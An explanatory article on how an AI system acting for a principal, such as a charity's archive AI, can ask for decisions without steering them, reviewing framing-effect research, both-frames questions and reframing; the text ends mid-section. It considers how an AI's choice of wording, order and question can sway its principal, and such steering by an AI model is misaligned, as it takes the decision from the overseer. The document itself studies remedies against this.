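# How to ask a human for a decision without steering it: multiple framings, random order, opposing advisers and questions set by the principal

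## How can the wording of a question change the answer?

An AI system that acts for a person or an organisation (its principal) sometimes has to ask the principal for a decision. Asking is meant to leave the choice with the human, but the AI writes the question, and extensive research on human judgment shows that the form of a question can change the answer. The best-studied case is the framing effect, in which two descriptions of the same facts produce different answers. Researchers have proposed several remedies, including giving both descriptions together, asking twice, shuffling the options, bringing in an adviser who argues the other side, and letting the principal write the question. Judging these remedies requires knowing how large the problem is and how to measure it. The evidence on both points comes from experiments in which human researchers questioned students or members of the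 public, and these experiments did not test whether the findings also apply when an AI consults its principal.

Suppose a charity uses an AI system to look after its digital archive. A storage array holding 9,000 scanned records is failing, and the AI has two plans. One would certainly save 3,000 records and give up the rest. The other would attempt a full repair, with a one-in-three chance of saving all 9,000 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. The charity's director has to choose, but she can't inspect the array or check the odds herself, so nearly everything she knows about the choice comes from the AI's message.

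The AI controls how that message describes the plans. It can write that the first plan saves 3,000 records or that it loses 6,000. It also controls the order: which plan comes first, and what the director reads or answers before she reaches the choice. Finally, it controls which question she gets, and could instead have asked whether to pay an outside recovery firm or which records matter most. Even neutral wording about two plans doesn't help a director who would have wanted a third, so this power over the agenda needs its own remedies.

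In surveys, answers can change with the wording of a question, the order of questions and the choice of question. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, notes that in the mid-1970s between 44 and 48 per cent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22 per cent would "forbid" it. Order made a larger difference in an older survey. When asked whether the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters, 36 per cent of respondents agreed, but 73 per cent agreed if they had first answered whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American reporters. An example of the choice of question is that opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether the speaker treats it as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

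When two wordings are logically equivalent, a difference between the answers is hard to defend. The reporters question is different, as Druckman points out, because the earlier question introduces a norm of even-handedness, which a sensible person might well act on. The same goes for the rally. So a changed answer is clear evidence of steering only when nothing has changed except the description or the order of the options.

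### The disease problem

The standard demonstration comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. Two programmes could combat it, and the students were to treat the estimates of their consequences as exact. One group read how many people each programme would save (the gain frame), and a second group read how many would die (the loss frame).

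| | Gain frame (152 people) | Loss frame (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Share choosing it | 72% | 22% |
| Risky option | 1/3 probability that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that none are | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 die |
| Share choosing it | 28% | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the two columns describe the same pair of programmes. The programmes also have the same expected result, since a one-third chance of saving all 600 people saves 200 on average. It isn't an error to prefer either the certain outcome or the gamble, but the swing of 50 percentage points between the two wordings needs explaining. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

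Each person answered only one version, so nobody in the experiment contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike to begin with, at least half of the respondents would have chosen differently had they seen the other version. Let *a* be the share of people who would take the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame, and *b* the share who would do the opposite. Then *a* − *b* = 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points, so *a* must be at least 50 per cent. We cannot tell from the data which respondents would have switched. The reason they would have switched is disputed. Some theories explain it by people's attitudes to gains and losses, and others by what each description leaves unsaid.

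### Risky choices, attributes and goals

Some framing effects don't involve a gamble. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) sorted framing experiments into types, and most later work follows its scheme. The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between options that differ in risk, and the wording of the outcomes changes how much risk they accept.

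In attribute framing, people evaluate a single object after reading either a favourable or an unfavourable description of one of its properties. Peng, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, had Chinese undergraduates rate a medicine from 1 (very bad) to 6 (very good). The average rating was 4.36 among students who read that 70 of 100 patients had got better, and 3.26 among those who read that 30 of 100 had not.

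In goal framing, a speaker tries to persuade someone to take an action by describing either the benefit of taking it or the harm of not taking it. In another question used by Peng and colleagues, a doctor tells a bacon lover either that stopping would lower his cholesterol and his risk of heart disease or that continuing would raise them. On a scale from 1 (surely stop) to 6 (surely continue), answers averaged 2.56 after the first wording and 2.10 after the second, so the warning was somewhat more persuasive here.

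An AI can encounter all of these kinds of framing in a week's work for the same principal. The choice between the two archive plans is a risky choice. A report can frame an attribute by saying that the backup routine succeeds 97 per cent of the time or that it fails 3 per cent of the time. A request to approve an upgrade frames a goal if it includes a paragraph on what the charity stands to lose without the upgrade.

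### How researchers measure the effect

The researcher randomly assigns people to the gain or the loss version, so that apart from the description the two groups differ only by chance, and then compares their answers. When people choose between options, the natural measure is the difference between the shares that pick a given option, which was 50 percentage points in the 1981 experiment. When they give ratings, it is the difference between the averages.

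To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two means by the pooled standard deviation, which is roughly the typical spread of answers within a group. The result is called Cohen's *d*. In the medicine example, a difference of 1.10 and a pooled standard deviation of about 1.64 give a *d* of 0.67. Peng and colleagues print 0.64, but the other statistics they report agree with the higher figure. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For shares, researchers can use a similar measure, Cohen's *h*, which is the difference between 2·arcsin√*p* for the two groups, where *p* is the share choosing an option. The shares of 72 and 22 per cent in the original disease problem give an *h* of 1.05, which is a very large effect.

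Suppose an experimenter adds a technique to the question to remove the framing effect, compares the two frames and finds no statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that the technique works. The data are consistent with no effect, but in a small study they are also consistent with a wide range of other values. For example, if the true gap between two groups of fifty people is ten points, say 25 against 35 per cent, the margin of error on the measured gap is about 18 points either way, and the study will find no significant difference about four times in five.

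Several experimenters described both options of a disease-type problem completely, stating what happens to everyone at risk, and the framing effect typically vanished. Most of these studies had fewer than 100 participants in the relevant comparison. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, ran the comparison with 477 American adults, each of whom made four choices. Participants chose the risky option 25.0 per cent of the time in the gain frame and 34.9 per cent in the loss frame, a gap of about ten points that is very unlikely to be due to chance. DeKay acknowledges that the earlier studies differed in other ways, including that many used participants in other countries, but he thinks sampling error alone could explain the whole discrepancy.

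The right test measures the framing effect with and without the technique. Some participants answer the ordinary question and others answer it with the technique added, and half of each group see the gain frame and half the loss frame. The technique attenuates the framing effect if the effect without it (*F*₀) is reliably larger than the effect with it (*F*₁). In the experiment just described, 23.8 per cent of participants given the ordinary descriptions chose the risky option in the gain frame and 47.5 per cent in the loss frame, a gap of 23.7 points. By simple subtraction, the complete descriptions reduced that gap by about 14 points, to ten. This is attenuation, but showing that the technique removed the effect would require an estimate of *F*₁ precise enough to exclude any gap large enough to matter.

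Such tests need four times as many participants to estimate the difference between the two gaps as precisely as a single gap. There are four groups instead of two, and each has to be twice as large because the uncertainty of both gaps enters the result. This partly explains why the literature on remedies contains so many small studies with confident conclusions.

### Why a smaller effect need not mean a better decision

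A technique can eliminate the framing effect and still be a bad way to ask a question. If it confuses people so much that they give up and toss a coin, half will choose the sure option in both the gain frame and the loss frame, so the framing effect is zero. The effect is also zero if the technique pushes everybody to take the sure option, however the options are described. Druckman treats consistency across arbitrary wordings as one requirement of a competent preference and freedom from manipulation as another. A technique that pushes everybody to the same answer would meet the first requirement but plainly fail the second.

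Testing whether a remedy improves decisions requires a problem in which one answer is better than another. The disease problem's two programmes are equally good on average, but Tversky and Kahneman include a suitable problem in the same paper. They asked 150 people to look at two decisions and then make both. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. They found that 73 per cent took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while 3 per cent did the reverse.

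Combined, the popular pair of choices gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair is better on both counts, with a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. When the researchers offered the combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. A version with real money produced a similar pattern of inferior choices. The problem goes beyond wording, because an AI that splits one decision into two requests can get a steady, sincere answer to each and still end up with a combination that the principal would reject if shown it as a whole.

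A framing effect sometimes comes from misunderstanding, in which case the information needs fixing. In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) studied a well-known question about lung cancer treatment that McNeil and colleagues devised in 1982. In its mortality version, of 100 people having surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. For radiation the figures are 0, 23 and 78, so surgery has the lower death toll after five years. Among 150 students in Milan, 81.3 per cent preferred surgery when they read the survival figures and 20.0 per cent when they read the mortality figures. Students of medicine and statistics showed the effect, as did lay students.

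Their spoken comments pointed to the reason. Many had added up numbers that were already running totals. That sum gives 108 deaths per 100 patients for surgery and 101 for radiation, which is impossible and also ranks the treatments in the wrong order. Macchi and Zulato rewrote the mortality version with numbers that could be added (10 die during treatment, 22 more by one year, 34 more by five years), and report that the framing effect disappeared. With 180 students spread over four groups, this result deserves the caution set out above, although a third study with 430 participants pointed the same way. More usefully here, they also checked comprehension, which improved with the new format. A smaller framing effect is much better evidence for a remedy when understanding also improves.

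### How large the effects are, and where they are weak

Later studies have replicated the disease problem's effect many times, at about half its original strength. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* describes the Many Labs project, which tested 13 well-known psychological effects on 6,344 participants in 36 samples and counted every result, whatever it showed. The effect of risky-choice framing was *d* = 0.60. *To save or lose?* (2022) reports an effect of almost the same size (*h* = 0.61) for a version of the disease problem given to 102,830 people in 49 countries.

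Effect sizes are somewhat lower in meta-analyses, which pool published experiments. Kühberger's large meta-analysis of 1998 gave an average of 0.31 across many kinds of framing experiment. Steiger and Kühberger got 0.52 in 2018, after correcting for journals' tendency to print significant results. In an earlier meta-analysis of problems modelled closely on the original, 63 per cent of people chose the sure option in the gain frame and 41 per cent in the loss frame, a gap of 22 points. DeKay measured a similar gap of 23.7 points with ordinary descriptions, in choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, though this figure rests on only 118 of his 1,697 participants. The sure option received slightly more than half of their choices in one frame and many more in the other, so framing need not reverse the majority.

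A gap of 20 to 25 points is thus a fair expectation for an unprotected question about a sure thing and a gamble. The gap should be smaller for other kinds of question. Piñon and Gambara (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect*, pooled 151 estimates from 51 papers and found an average *d* of 0.44 for risky choices and 0.26 for attributes. They also report 0.44 for goal framing, but that number is misleading because they scored any difference between the wordings as positive, since the effect had no agreed direction. Results that pointed in opposite directions therefore added up when they should have cancelled. O'Keefe and Jensen, who kept track of the direction, found differences of around 0.10. When researchers tested gain and loss wordings of COVID-19 health messages in 84 countries, the loss wordings made people more anxious but changed their intentions and policy attitudes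 little or not at all.

Uncorrected estimates also overstate how much framing changes moral judgments. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect of *d* = 0.50 for designs in which each person sees one frame. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.22. Selective publication therefore seems to have accounted for more than half of the apparent effect, unlike in research on risky choice.

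In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman tested the wording of four real political issues, including drinking water and access to hospitals, on a representative sample of American adults. People who read how many Americans had unsafe water, for example, were more worried and angrier than people who read how many had safe water, and more inclined to think the problem deserved government attention. But support for a policy was the same whether its description promised more of the good outcome or less of the bad one. If this holds for principals, describing a problem negatively will do more to get them to consider it than to win their approval for a particular solution.

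The direction of the effect also varies. In the disease problem, a loss frame makes people more willing to gamble. In the lung cancer question, survival figures make people more willing to accept surgery, which is the riskier choice in the short run because some patients die during the operation. In the original study by McNeil and colleagues, 75 per cent chose surgery when given survival figures, against 58 per cent when given mortality figures. An AI therefore cannot neutralise its wording by applying a standard correction for loss frames, because in a case like the lung cancer question the correction would add to the bias.

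## Does showing the gain and the loss description together remove the effect?

The most direct remedy for a one-sided description is a both-frames question, which states the gain and the loss for each option together. The charity's director would read that a plan saves 3,000 records and loses 6,000. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, recommends this for medical advice, so a doctor would say that five years after an operation 90 per cent of patients are alive and 10 per cent are dead. The change adds only a few words. Whether it works depends on why one-sided descriptions change people's answers, which researchers still dispute.

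### What the rival explanations predict

One explanation, proposed by Levin and colleagues, is that a favourable description calls up favourable associations, which then influence judgment. People rate minced beef more highly when the label says 75% lean than when it says 25% fat, because "lean" has pleasant associations and "fat" doesn't. A label with both words should call up both kinds of association, so ratings should fall between those for the two separate labels.

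Another explanation is that readers concentrate on the side the text mentions and neglect the other, even though they could work it out by subtraction. If so, naming both sides should help, provided readers give them equal attention. A related idea, query theory, holds that people look for reasons in the order the description suggests and find the most reasons in their first search. If that is right, a question that gives both descriptions still favours whichever side it mentions first.

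In risky choices, the framing effect may arise because part of the description is missing. Both versions of the disease problem describe the gamble in full but give only half of the sure option's outcome, either the 200 people saved or the 400 who die. The sure option therefore looks purely good in one version and purely bad in the other. If this explains the effect, it should disappear when the sure option reads "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved".

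Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory implies that completing an option's description should not change people's choices. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and an outcome *x* with probability *p* adds *w*(*p*)·*v*(*x*) to an option's value, where *v* is the subjective value of the outcome and *w* is the weight people give to its probability. The added clause describes an outcome of zero lives saved. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) explains that this clause adds nothing to the option's value because *v*(0) = 0.

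A final explanation is that people treat the frame as evidence, because speakers don't choose their descriptions at random. In an experiment by McKenzie and Nelson, people were more likely to call a half-filled cup "half empty" if it had started out full, and listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to infer that it had. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "information leakage" for the way a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions gives the listener a clue about what is normal or expected. Showing both descriptions removes most of this clue, leaving only their order, so the effect should shrink. It should return if the reader gets the same information in another way.

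### Both descriptions in words and in a chart

Gamliel and Kreiner (2013), in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, tested words and charts in three experiments in Israel. Participants imagined that a young acquaintance had asked them about a driving instructor. They learned that 85 per cent of the instructor's students passed the driving test first time, or that 15 per cent failed, and rated from 1 to 7 whether they would recommend the instructor. The last column of the table gives the difference between the favourable and unfavourable versions.

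| Experiment | Outcomes named in words | Chart | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (141 students) | One | None | 1.08 |
| 1 | One | One outcome highlighted | 0.94 |
| 2 (155 train passengers) | One | None | 0.62 |
| 2 | Both | None | 0.52 |
| 3 (149 train passengers) | Both | One outcome highlighted | 0.36 |
| 3 | Both | Both outcomes coloured | −0.25 |

In the first experiment, half of the students got a pie chart instead of the percentage. The slice for passing (or for failing) was red, and the rest of the pie had only a faint outline. The effect was almost as large with the chart as with words, so a picture can also be one-sided.

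The second experiment tested a sentence that gave both frames, without a chart. Some people read that 85 per cent pass while 15 per cent fail, and others read the same two facts in the opposite order. Since the information was identical, only order or chance could produce a difference. The difference was 0.52, only slightly less than the 0.62 for one-sided sentences. Gamliel and Kreiner conclude that putting one outcome first is enough to cause a considerable bias.

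This is weak evidence against the remedy because, with about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on the reduction of 0.10 is roughly 0.64 either way. The sentence giving both frames may have removed the whole effect or none of it.

In the third experiment, participants read only that some students pass and some fail, and a pie chart showed the proportions. When the chart highlighted one outcome, the difference was 0.36. When both slices had strong colours, one red and one green, it was −0.25, meaning that people who read about failing first gave slightly higher ratings. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. The −0.25 comes from 74 people and has a margin of error of about 0.46, so the data are consistent with a reversed effect, but not with an effect much above 0.2 in the usual direction.

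This result is encouraging for a question that gives both frames with a balanced chart. The evidence that the second coloured slice caused the improvement is weaker, because the test comparing the two kinds of chart narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.065). A comparison with the 0.52 for words alone would look stronger, but that figure comes from a separate experiment, and people were not randomly assigned between the two.

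An earlier study by Garcia-Retamero and Galesic placed the same balanced chart next to one-sided sentences about health. According to Gamliel and Kreiner, the chart reduced the framing effect without eliminating it, and it helped people with poor number skills the most. They suspect the one-sided sentences caused the remaining effect. If they are right, a chart cannot fully make up for a slanted sentence, and the AI has to balance both the chart and the sentence.

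Kreiner and Gamliel's later paper, *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, found that giving both descriptions in words, without a chart, reduced the framing effect much more than in their earlier work. The 400 online participants read or heard descriptions of beef (80 per cent lean, or 20 per cent fat) and a basketball player (who makes 70 per cent of his free throws, or misses 30 per cent). One-sided descriptions produced an effect of *d* = 0.93 in writing and 1.18 in speech. With both sides, the figures were 0.16 and 0.09. Listeners can't go back over a sentence, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on rereading.

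Kreiner and Gamliel present this as a replication of their 2013 findings, although in 2013 the both-frames sentence had barely helped. Chance could explain much of the discrepancy, since the reductions for written text (0.10 in the driving study and 0.77 here) differ by 0.67, with a margin of error of about 0.84. The later study deserves more weight because it had somewhat larger groups and its spoken version gave the same result. A both-frames sentence therefore probably shrinks the effect for a single attribute considerably, but it is much less certain how much of an order effect it leaves.

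### Why "both" may not be neutral

Even if people who see both descriptions answer the same way whichever comes first, their answers could be midway between the answers people give to the gain description alone and the loss description alone, or close to one of them. To find out which, a researcher needs one group that sees both descriptions and two groups that each see only one.

Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, gave a cancer problem to 404 first-year medical students in China, divided into these three groups. In the problem, of 100 patients who have surgery, 50 die in the operation and 40 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, none die during treatment and 20 are alive after five years. Some students chose for themselves and others advised a patient. All answered on a scale from 1 (confident choice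 of radiation) to 6 (confident choice of surgery). Their average answers were as follows.

| | Survival figures only | Both | Mortality figures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |
| Choosing for oneself | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |

Overall, students who read both sets of figures leaned significantly more towards surgery than those who read only mortality figures, and did not differ significantly from those who read only survival figures. In each row, the average for the both-frames group lies between the other two, between 70 and 80 per cent of the way from the mortality average to the survival average. With 63 to 75 students per group, the true position could easily be the midpoint, so these results don't show that giving both descriptions has the same effect as giving only the favourable one.

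The order of the figures may also have biased the answers. The description of surgery says that 50 patients live and 50 die, and then that after five years 10 of the survivors are dead and 40 are alive. It begins and ends with survival, as does the description of radiation. No group read the reverse order, so the study can't separate the effect of showing both figures from the effect of their order.

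Wording made a clear difference only when the students advised a patient, but the paper's statistics on whether the two situations differ are inconsistent. If they do differ, this matters for principals who decide for others, as the director does for everyone who uses the archive.

Armstrong and colleagues had found a similar pattern with graphs in 2002. They showed people survival curves, mortality curves or both, and asked about preventive surgery. Peng, He and colleagues report that people who saw only mortality curves were less likely to prefer surgery than either of the other groups. They were also less accurate in answering questions about what the curves showed. Any similarity between the other two groups' choices could therefore reflect their better understanding of the facts.

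Other results don't settle whether showing both descriptions tilts answers towards the favourable side. Leong and colleagues mention evidence that double descriptions attract relatively favourable ratings. But in the driving-instructor experiment that used words alone, average ratings were about the same whether people read one outcome or both. A question that gives both descriptions is fairer than one that gives only one, because it withholds neither, but an AI shouldn't treat the answer as what the principal would have said without any framing.

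These choices were hypothetical, and showing both descriptions may have less of a framing effect to remove in real ones. Gigerenzer cites a review of 40 studies that found a framing effect for consent to surgery, but no evidence of one for medication or immunisation, or for real decisions.

### Completing the sure option

For choices between a sure thing and a gamble, DeKay and Dou, in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, offer a simple way to calculate what a description should do. They give an option a valence *V* of +1 if its description mentions only the good outcome, −1 if it mentions only the bad outcome, and 0 if it mentions both. The preference for the gamble should then rise with

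*V*(gamble) − *V*(sure option).

In the standard disease problem, the gamble scores 0 in both frames. The sure option scores +1 in the gain frame ("200 people will be saved") and −1 in the loss frame ("400 people will die"). Subtracting the sure option's score from the gamble's gives −1 in the gain frame, which favours the sure option, and +1 in the loss frame, which favours the gamble. If the sure option states both how many people will be saved and how many will die, it scores 0 in both frames, so the predicted framing effect is zero.

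By the same arithmetic, the usual result should reverse if the sure option is described only as "400 people will not be saved" in the gain version and only as "200 people will not die" in the loss version. The difference is then +1 in the gain frame and −1 in the loss frame, so people should gamble more in the gain frame.

DeKay and Dou tested nine combinations of descriptions in each frame, which allows 81 comparisons between a gain and a loss version. They used samples of 906 people online and 521 students, plus the larger sample from DeKay's 2026 experiment. In all three samples, the framing effect grew, shrank or reversed depending on how they paired the descriptions. Prospect theory can't explain this pattern, because under that theory the added clauses should have no value.

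Incomplete descriptions cannot fully explain the framing effect either. Gigerenzer relied on the earlier studies in which complete descriptions made the effect disappear, but in DeKay's experiment a gap of about ten points remained. DeKay reports that, of the versions of the valence model he tested, only a rescaled one could account for the results.

The wording of the completed options may be another reason for the ten points. In the gain frame people are saved or not saved, and in the loss frame they die or do not die. Each version is complete, but "saved" and "die" may still call up different associations, as Levin and colleagues would expect.

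A true both-frames question uses both the gain and the loss wording, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 will die." The gain and loss versions then differ only in the order of the clauses, so no framing effect in the strict sense is possible. DeKay's result is therefore not evidence against both-frames questions, but it does show that an AI should do more than supply the missing number. "Saves 3,000 records and does not save 6,000" gives both numbers, but "saves 3,000 records and loses 6,000" also gives the director both descriptions.

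### When it is reasonable to react to a frame

Information leakage raises an objection to trying to remove framing effects at all. If the speaker's choice of frame carries useful information, a listener who ignores it discards evidence.

Gigerenzer gives the example of a heart patient who is told that 90 per cent of patients are alive five years after surgery. To decide sensibly, the patient also needs to know how many survive without surgery. The doctor hasn't said, but the wording hints at the answer. In experiments by McKenzie and Nelson, 80 to 94 per cent of participants chose the survival description when fewer patients would survive without the treatment, and a smaller share chose it when more patients would survive without it. So a patient who becomes more willing to have the operation after hearing "alive" may have soundly inferred that fewer patients survive without it.

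In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that reacting differently to two descriptions can be irrational only if the descriptions are information equivalent. This means that each description entails the other, which makes them logically equivalent, and that both give the listener the same information relevant to the choice.

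McKenzie and colleagues add that people often have no complete ranking of their options. Someone may value a hat at between 10 and 20 dollars, with no exact price in mind. If they would pay 14 dollars for it after one description and refuse after another, neither choice conflicts with what they value. Conflicting values can also leave a ranking incomplete, as when Sartre's student was torn between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother. McKenzie and colleagues also report that participants in recent studies often saw nothing unreasonable in answering differently under different frames, and that hearing arguments for and against consistency barely changed their minds.

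This is a good defence of the person who answers, but a much weaker one of the AI that asks. If the director has no settled preference between 3,000 certain records and a chance of saving them all, she makes no mistake by choosing either plan, but a one-sided message still lets the AI's wording determine her choice. The hint in the wording is also useful only if the speaker chooses words the way listeners assume, and the director may not know why her AI wrote "saves" instead of "loses".

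Leong and colleagues tested whether inferences of this kind can produce a framing effect by themselves. They told some students that a high-school basketball player had made 40 per cent of his shots, and others that he had missed 60 per cent. These students guessed how a typical player performs rather than rating this one. On average, students given the "made" description guessed that typical players make 42 per cent of their shots, and those given the "missed" description guessed 49 per cent.

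The researchers then passed each guess to another student as background information about typical players. These new students all read both that the player himself made 40 per cent of his shots and that he missed 60 per cent. They still valued him more highly when the background figure came from someone who had read "made" (5.50 against 4.46 on a scale from 0 to 10). The effect (*d* = 0.40) was about half the 0.81 that one-sided descriptions produced, although the difference between the two effects was not significant.

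The second group's ratings of the player closely followed the background figure, falling as the supposed typical performance rose. So a question that gives both the gain and the loss description can still steer the principal if the AI puts a slanted comparison next to it.

If readers use frames to fill gaps in their knowledge, people who already know the typical figure should react less to the frame. In a second experiment, Leong and colleagues gave 364 people a quiz on professional basketball and asked them to rate a player described as either making 60 per cent of his free throws or missing 40 per cent. The estimated gap between the frames was 2.27 points for people with no correct answers and 0.56 for people who got all six right. In a medical question, where basketball knowledge doesn't help, the gap was about 2.4 points at every quiz score. This counts against the association account,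 because "missed" should sound just as bad to an expert. The result is less certain because a later, unplanned analysis found the predicted pattern only among women; men showed no framing effect whatever their score.

An AI can answer the objection by stating what a listener would otherwise have to infer from the frame. When it asks a question in both frames, it should include an accurate, relevant comparison, such as how often repairs of this kind succeed or what happens if nobody acts, and say where the figure comes from. The principal then loses no information when the AI drops the one-sided wording.

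### The slant of the question itself

A message can describe an option evenly and then ask how good it is. *The Role of Attention in Framing* (Gamliel, Barokas and Kreiner, 2026) reports three experiments in which both the description and the question varied. People judged the same facts more favourably after a question such as "how good?" than after one such as "how bad?". When the question ran against the description, as when "how bad?" followed a success rate, the framing effect shrank for text and disappeared for graphs.

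Gamliel and colleagues attribute this to attention. A question about failure makes the reader look for the side that the description left out, and a graph already shows that side. In earlier work consistent with this explanation, *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (2018), two of them, Kreiner and Gamliel, asked participants a question that directed them to the unmentioned side before they gave their rating. The bias disappeared when this question was about the same scenario, but fell only moderately when it was about something unrelated. Kreiner and Gamliel accept that associations may still contribute.

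Asking "how bad?" after every favourable description would be a poor rule for an AI, because the two opposing biases may not be equally strong. It is safer to describe both sides and then ask a neutral question. "Which plan do you choose?" is better than "Do you approve Plan A?", which encourages the director to judge Plan A by its strengths.

### One question, rewritten

A one-sided message to the director might read:

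> The archive's storage array is failing. Plan A will save 3,000 records. Plan B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 9,000 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. Do you approve Plan A?

The sure option has only its good half, and the question asks about that option alone. If the AI also knows that none of the records will survive without a repair, a both-frames version could read:

> The archive's storage array is failing. It still holds all 9,000 records, but none will survive if we do nothing. Plan A saves 3,000 records and loses 6,000. Plan B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 9,000 and losing none, and a two-in-three chance of saving none and losing all 9,000. Which plan do you choose?

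The second sentence compares Plan A both with what the charity has today, against which it loses 6,000 records, and with doing nothing, against which it saves 3,000. Using only one comparison would push the director towards seeing the plans as losses or as gains. The message still lists saving before losing in each plan, because one has to come first.

In the experiments with balanced charts, participants rated a single driving instructor, so expecting the same benefit in a choice that involves a gamble is an extrapolation. A suitable chart would have three horizontal bars of equal length, each representing all 9,000 records. Plan A would have one bar, with a blue third labelled "3,000 saved" and an orange two-thirds labelled "6,000 lost". Plan B would have two bars under the heading "One of these will happen". The first would be entirely blue and labelled "1 chance in 3: 9,000 saved, 0 lost".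 The second would be entirely orange, twice as thick, and labelled "2 chances in 3: 0 saved, 9,000 lost". Both colours should be equally strong, because a faded orange would turn the chart back into a gain frame.

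## What should be done when the two descriptions get different answers?

Reframing can reveal whether the wording mattered to a particular principal, while a both-frames question can't because it produces only one answer. The AI describes the plans by what they save and asks the director to choose, then describes the same plans by what they lose and asks again. If she switches plans, the AI doesn't yet know what she wants and needs a rule for what to do next. Even matching answers need careful interpretation, because the first description still influences her when she reads the second.

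### Why the first description lingers

In *Sticky prospects*, Ledgerwood and Boydstun (2014) gave participants a problem with 600 lives at stake. Some read how many lives would be lost under each programme and then how many would be saved, and others read the descriptions in the opposite order. Switching from the loss frame to the gain frame changed people's willingness to take risks less than switching from gain to loss. If people responded only to the current description, they would shift equally in both directions, so the loss frame must have had a more lasting effect. Other experiments in the series suggest this is because converting losses into gains is harder than the reverse, since participants took longer to solve an arithmetic problem that required it.

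Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks (2017), in *A Negativity Bias in Reframing Shapes Political Preferences Even in Partisan Contexts*, measured the difference in an experiment, having fixed their analysis in advance. Their 1,212 online participants read about a state governor who took office when budget cuts threatened 10,000 jobs. One version said 40 per cent of the jobs had been saved, and the other said 60 per cent had been lost. Participants rated on a 100-point scale whether they favoured the governor or an opponent, and rated how likely they were to vote for each. They then read the other version and gave the ratings again.

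Among the 231 people who saw no party labels, the average of these ratings moved by 12.2 points when the description switched from jobs lost to jobs saved, and by 20.0 points when it switched the other way (*d* = 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.66). The same asymmetry appeared when the researchers named the candidates' parties. If reading about saved jobs first had no effect on the second rating, the full effect of the wording would be 20 points, and reading about lost jobs first would have cancelled about two-fifths of it. The true carry-over is probably larger, because *Sticky Frames and What's in a Name*, a later pair of experiments, found that a positive first description also weakens a negative one somewhat. Giving the object a new name did not reduce the bias in those experiments, so an AI shouldn't expect to get a fresh answer by calling Plan A "Option 1"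 the second time.

All of this concerns things people might lose. Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017), in *When Good Is Stickier Than Bad*, ran five studies with 1,566 participants to test whether the same is true of possible rewards. For example, a shop that charges customers 10 cents if they forget their bags presents a possible loss, while one that gives them 10 cents off if they bring their bags presents a possible reward. Either policy can be described positively (avoiding the fine, getting the discount) or negatively (paying the fine, missing the discount). For possible losses, the negative description was always stickier. For possible rewards, the positive description was stickier if the scenario was new to participants, but not if it was familiar. Sparks and Ledgerwood suggest that it is useful to be alert to danger in general but open to rewards when exploring something new.

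Because the failing archive is a possible loss, a dependence on wording is easier to detect if the AI begins with what each plan saves. The second description, of what each plan loses, is then more likely to change the director's mind. If the AI begins with the losses, she may choose the gamble twice partly because the first description is still affecting her. Even when the AI begins with what each plan saves, her last answer isn't necessarily the right one to act on, because she gives it just after reading about the losses. For an unfamiliar grant that could pay for new scans, the evidence favours describing the losses first.

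### Do people notice that the two questions match?

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, had the same people answer both versions of several problems and measured how much each person enjoys effortful thinking. This trait was unrelated to people's answers to the version they saw first, but those who enjoy thinking were more consistent across the two versions. LeBoeuf and Shafir conclude that thoughtful people are just as influenced by a single frame as others, but are more likely to answer consistently when they can see that the two answers should match.

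Someone who notices that the two descriptions are equivalent can answer consistently because she has worked out what she wants regardless of the wording. She can also just repeat her first answer, in which case the AI has measured the effect of its first message twice. The AI can't tell from her two answers which she did. Other people may notice the equivalence and not mind contradicting themselves, like many of the participants McKenzie and colleagues described.

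In the governor experiment, the researchers introduced the reworded figures as "additional information", which may have led some participants to look for new facts in them. An AI should say that the facts haven't changed. This will encourage some principals to repeat their first answer, but without it the director may switch plans because she thinks the situation is different.

### Counting only choices that survive both descriptions

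Economists usually infer what is better for people from what they choose, but this inference fails when the choice depends on the wording. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel propose keeping the inference where choices agree and dropping it where they conflict.

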